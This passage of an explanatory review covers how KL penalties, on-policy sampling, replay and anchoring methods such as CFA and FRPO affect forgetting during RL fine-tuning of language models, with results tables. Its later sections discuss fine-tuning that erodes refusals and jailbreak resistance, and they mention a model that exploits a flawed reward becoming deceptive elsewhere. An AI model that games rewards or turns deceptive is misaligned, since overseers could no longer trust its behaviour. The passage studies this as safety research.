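A harder test is to teach a model several tasks in a row. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven sets of questions about images in sequence. With supervised training, accuracy on ScienceQA, one of the seven, fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end. Accuracy on MMMU, a general benchmark, fell from 52.1% to 40.1% with supervised training but rose to 54.2% with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.01, but Lai and colleagues concluded from ablations that the difference was mainly due to something else. They credit the way GRPO concentrates its updates on problems the model can already partly solve.

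Other experiments suggest that retention depends on where the training text comes from. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. One sampled answers from the current policy and trained only on the correct ones, and it preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. Another trained on both good and bad answers, all from other sources, and caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training. Chen and colleagues found that REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method without GRPO's group comparison, produced less learning than GRPO but also little forgetting. Training on the policy's own current outputs therefore explains the retention better than the penalty or GRPO's way of computing advantages does.

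The outputs have to come from a reasonably recent version of the model. In the table, supervised training on the initial model's own correct answers made the model forget heavily. This is a problem for the target view, because those answers are samples from the filtered model, which is the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_ref), so the old abilities were lost even though the target was nearby. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues drew only five answers per prompt, so a model that fitted them closely learned those particular texts rather than the filtered distribution. A smaller learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned less. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting without reducing how much the model learned.

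Sampling from the policy also protects existing abilities only partly. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with two bell curves, one for existing knowledge and one for the new skill. Minimizing KL(π‖π*), as reinforcement learning does, moved the new-skill curve to its target and left the existing-knowledge curve almost unchanged. When they placed the target further away, the existing-knowledge curve began to move too.

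Experiments with the clothing and digit images show a similar contrast. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small network on clothing alone and then used GRPO to teach it the parity task. Its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. Shenfeld and colleagues' network had already learned some of the digit task before reinforcement learning began, which probably explains much of the difference. Reinforcement learning preserves old abilities best when the model can already do part of the new task.

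### A penalty on the training prompts only

Kumar and colleagues found large losses in vision-language models too. They trained each model on a single task for 600 steps and tested it on ten other benchmarks. Average scores changed little, because gains in science and reasoning offset severe losses in skills such as counting objects. They therefore reported the worst loss on any benchmark, as a percentage of the original score. The table shows this figure after training on MedBookVQA, a set of medical image questions. The last column gives the results for their own method, content-free anchoring (CFA).

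| Model | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | CFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.4% | 36.0% | 0.3% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 56.6% | 25.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 13.4% | 52.7% | 3.6% |

The penalty roughly halved the worst loss for two models and almost quadrupled it for the third, Gemma. Each figure comes from one run, so the Gemma result may be partly chance. Even the two models the penalty helped lost a quarter or more of their score on at least one benchmark.

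One reason is that the code computes the penalty only on training prompts. In the earlier approximation of the KL for a small change δ in the weights, ½ δᵀFδ, the Fisher matrix F depends on the prompts. Suppose moving the weights one unit in some direction gives a KL of ½ × 0.001 = 0.0005 nats on the medical training questions and ½ × 10 = 5 nats on counting questions. The penalty hardly resists this movement, because it includes only the 0.0005 nats. Kumar and colleagues call the largest such ratio, over all the directions in which training moves the weights, the transfer coefficient. If this direction has the largest ratio, the coefficient is 10,000, and keeping the KL on training prompts below ε guarantees only that the KL on counting questions stays below 10,000ε.

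A policy gradient has no component in a parameter direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged. The danger comes from directions that change the model's outputs slightly on the training prompts and a lot elsewhere. Raising β increases the penalty on movement in those directions, but also on every useful change to outputs on the training prompts.

CFA applies the constraint to other text instead. Before training, the base model processes 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens, and the code stores a summary of its predictions at each position. During training, a penalty grows as the policy's predictions on the same sequences move away from the stored ones. The distance between the two depends on the model's internal representations of tokens, so replacing a word with a near-synonym increases the penalty less than replacing it with an unrelated word.

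Random tokens preserved these skills well, even though they contain no counting questions or documents. Across three Qwen model sizes and three training tasks, losses never exceeded 9.1%. With enough sequences, random tokens worked as well as a curated set of real images and questions, or better. This makes sense if the anchors only need to detect weight changes that would alter the model's behaviour elsewhere, whatever the text is about.

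CFA differs from penalized GRPO in its reinforcement learning algorithm and its measure of distance as well as its prompts, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. When Kumar and colleagues applied both distances to the same anchors, KL generally preserved less than the new one. In a cleaner comparison, adding CFA to GSPO, the algorithm it was built on, reduced the worst loss from 43.1% to 5.1% on InternVL and from 48.0% to 3.6% on Gemma. According to the paper's theory, random anchors can't protect a skill that conflicts directly with the new task. The four text-only models in the study forgot far less to begin with, so the case for anchoring is strongest for vision-language models.

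### Skills that the base model never had

A model can also forget what it learned earlier in the same run, even when the training problems stay the same. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of forgetting. The policy determines which problems get a mix of right and wrong answers, and so provide a training signal. It also determines which solutions it samples and reinforces. The data it effectively learns from therefore changes as the policy changes.

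Average accuracy can hide this, so Shen and colleagues split the change into two parts. Attained gain is the rise from a problem's initial success rate to its highest rate at any checkpoint so far. Unrecovered loss is the fall from that highest rate to the current one. If a model's success rate on a problem goes from 20% to 80% and back to 50%, the attained gain is 60 points, the unrecovered loss is 30, and the net improvement is the gain minus the loss, or 30 points. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, which inflates both numbers. As a check, they also picked the best checkpoint using half of the sampled answers and measured its success rate on the other half.

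They first used supervised training to isolate the effect of data order. They collected successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and trained two fresh copies of the base model on them, one in the original order and one in random order. In all six settings, the original order caused more unrecovered loss. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learning to program, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 in random order.

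Answers can't be shuffled into random order during reinforcement learning, because the model hasn't generated the later ones yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored successful answers and kept training on a sample of them alongside the new ones, favouring problems the model had recently found hard. They call this replay. The table compares GRPO with and without replay, and neither version has a KL penalty. The numbers are percentages or percentage points.

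| Model and task | Training | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | GRPO | 28.2 | 17.5 | 34.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | GRPO with replay | 22.1 | 4.5 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | GRPO | 30.6 | 6.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | GRPO with replay | 27.9 | 3.2 | 67.0 | 83.5 |

In mathematics, replay lowered the peaks but preserved much more of what the model had learned, and it raised final accuracy by 6.9 points. In both settings, pass@64 still ended slightly below the base model's. The largest gain came on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Ordinary GRPO stopped improving on these puzzles within 150 steps because the model had forgotten earlier solutions and no longer sampled any correct answers to learn from. It finished at 31.8%, versus 58.6% with replay.

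Shen and colleagues then tested a KL penalty toward the initial model, with β at 0.001 and 0.01. In mathematics, both values limited the attained gain and left more unrecovered loss than replay did. Neither matched replay's final accuracy or pass@64. In programming, the stronger penalty of 0.01 reduced unrecovered loss and preserved most of the base model's pass@64, but the model gained much less than with replay.

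The difference between the tasks probably reflects what the base model could already do. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 85.8% of the programming problems within 64 attempts, but only 63.6% of the mathematics problems. It could already produce most of the programming solutions worth protecting. More of the mathematics solutions appeared during training, and a penalty toward the base model does not protect those.

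Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and training raises this to 90%. That requires a KL of at least 3.8 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.038 at β = 0.01. If the policy then slips back to 1%, the penalty on this problem can fall to zero, but the expected reward falls by 0.89, so losing the skill still lowers the overall objective. However, once the success rate is back at 1%, most groups of eight samples contain no correct answer. In those groups, only the penalty still affects the policy, and it pulls the policy toward the base model, which is wrong 99% of the time.

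Resetting the reference while the policy is at 90% would change this. Slipping back to 1% would then mean a KL divergence of at least 2.2 nats, so the penalty would discourage it. But a reset also makes any skill the model has already lost harder to recover. Replay avoids both problems because it raises the probability of stored correct answers, no matter when the model first found them, and doesn't preserve the wrong ones.

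The experiments also bear on the view that the penalty is now useful only for keeping training stable. On mathematics, GRPO collapsed at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶. Adding a KL penalty did not reliably prevent the collapse, but replay kept training stable at both rates. Replay at the higher rate also gained more and lost less than the penalized run at the lower rate. These models had at most 8 billion parameters. The penalized runs also kept a fixed reference, and resetting it might have given better results.

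### A cap or a delay

The penalty should eventually stop the drift if the target view is right, but may only delay it if the brake view is right. An idealized calculation suggests that a short run isn't enough to tell which view is right.

Take natural policy gradient on a single prompt, and let u be a response's log-ratio, ignoring a constant that all responses share. The reward raises u at rate r, and the penalty lowers it at rate βu. Starting from the reference model, this gives

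u(t) = (r/β) · (1 − e^(−βt))

Without the penalty, u(t) = r · t, so the penalized policy at time t is identical to the unpenalized policy at the earlier time (1 − e^(−βt))/β. When t is a tenth of 1/β, the penalized run is 5% behind. When t equals 1/β, it is 37% behind, and it never gets past the point that the unpenalized run reaches at time 1/β. The penalty therefore delays the run slightly at first and caps it later, though with a small β, a run may end long before the cap matters.

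KL can level off without a penalty, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the penalty caps drift. With a right-or-wrong reward, the unpenalized run in this calculation levels off at −log p, where p is the reference model's chance of a correct answer. Testing for a cap requires a matching run at β = 0, with both runs continuing well after accuracy stops rising. If KL keeps growing only in the unpenalized run, the penalty is a cap. The researchers should also measure KL on unrelated prompts, because other abilities may still decline when drift is capped on the training prompts.

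The evidence that the penalty caps drift from the reference is suggestive at best. In the overoptimization experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL levelled off earlier under stronger penalties. NVIDIA explained its resets in ProRL by saying that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, which is also consistent with a policy approaching a cap. But the resets moved the reference, so those runs don't show how long a fixed one would have limited drift. It is still unknown whether the penalty ever caps forgetting at the coefficients common in reasoning training.

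### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests before they train it on specialized tasks, so the later training can undo that work. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. They then measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), truthfulness, flattery and willingness to accept correction.

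GRPO changed the measures by an average of 1.53 percentage points, compared with 4.96 for supervised training. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, GRPO clearly shifted three and supervised training clearly shifted 18. All three GRPO shifts were in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but made up facts more often.

Every GRPO run used a k3 penalty in the loss with β = 0.005, so the retention could come from the penalty, from sampling the model's own outputs, or from both. The earlier ablations suggest that sampling is more likely to be the main cause, but they mostly measured abilities rather than refusals.

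Elcock and colleagues varied the penalty in supervised training. They added β · KL(π‖π_ref), computed over the whole vocabulary, and retrained two of the models. The table covers 112 measures and gives changes in percentage points.

| β in supervised training | Average change | Measures clearly shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

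This is direct evidence that a penalty can protect behaviour unrelated to the training task. But it took a coefficient a hundred times the one in the GRPO runs, and even then the models changed more than they did under GRPO. The table also doesn't compare models at equal task performance, so some of the protection may come from learning less. The penalty reversed improvements as well as damage, as expected, since it applies to both in the same way. If the reference model is too willing to help with harmful requests, a stronger penalty preserves that willingness too.

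Stopping training early would not have preserved the base model's abilities as effectively. In one supervised run on mathematics, the score for following instructions had already fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint, and it had fallen by 11.8 points by the end. In supervised training at least, much of the damage happens while the model is still learning the task.

Loss of readability is a different case, because it appears on the training prompts themselves, where the penalty does apply. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a weak KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model, but the model's reasoning still mixed languages and was often hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which addressed the problem more directly.

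Misalignment can also spread from narrow training to unrelated situations. For example, a model that learns to exploit a flawed reward may become deceptive elsewhere. The runs by Elcock and colleagues provide little evidence about this, because they used answer checks and program tests that were comparatively hard to exploit. It is a particular concern here that the penalty applies only to training prompts, since the harmful change appears on other prompts. A useful experiment would train models on an exploitable reward with no penalty, with an ordinary penalty, and with a penalty on unrelated text, then compare their behaviour outside the training task at equal reward.

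### Preparing a model for later drift

A developer who releases a model's weights can't make later users include a KL penalty when they fine-tune it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore try to make the model's behaviour robust before anyone fine-tunes it. They used GRPO to train models with up to 32 billion parameters to be safe, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics, apparently with supervised learning. Safety scores fell as the KL per token from the safety-trained model grew, and larger models lost less. At around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness scores had nearly collapsed as well.

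Their method, called FRPO, treats later fine-tuning as an adversary with a limited KL budget. For a policy π, it considers every policy Q whose average KL(Q‖π) is at most ρ, and it trains π so that even the worst of these still earns a high reward. The worst Q has a familiar form:

Q(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(−r(y)/λ)

This is the formula for the target π* with the sign of the reward reversed, with π as the reference and λ in place of β. Putting it back into the problem replaces the expected reward with

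−λ · log E_π[exp(−r/λ)]

which penalizes policies that occasionally do very badly. Suppose one model always earns 0.8, and another earns 1 in 80% of responses and 0 in the rest. Their average rewards are equal, but at λ = 0.5 the first scores 0.80 on this objective and the second only 0.59. A little fine-tuning could make the second model's failures much more common, whereas the first has no failures to amplify. The objective keeps the ordinary penalty toward the earlier reference model as a separate term.

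Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO preserved safety better than other methods under both supervised and reinforcement learning fine-tuning. In a separate test, they trained models on mathematics and then on programming, and the FRPO models kept 22% higher accuracy on the MATH benchmark than the GRPO models.

The protection has practical limits. A budget of 0.3 nats per token allows 6 nats over a 20-token refusal, which is enough to make a response certain even if the safety-trained model gave it a probability of only 0.25%. Because the budget is an average over prompts, fine-tuning can also far exceed it on harmful requests if it stays below it on others. Sabbaghi and colleagues tune λ rather than calculating it from a particular budget, so the method makes a model harder to damage but doesn't guarantee how much fine-tuning it can withstand.
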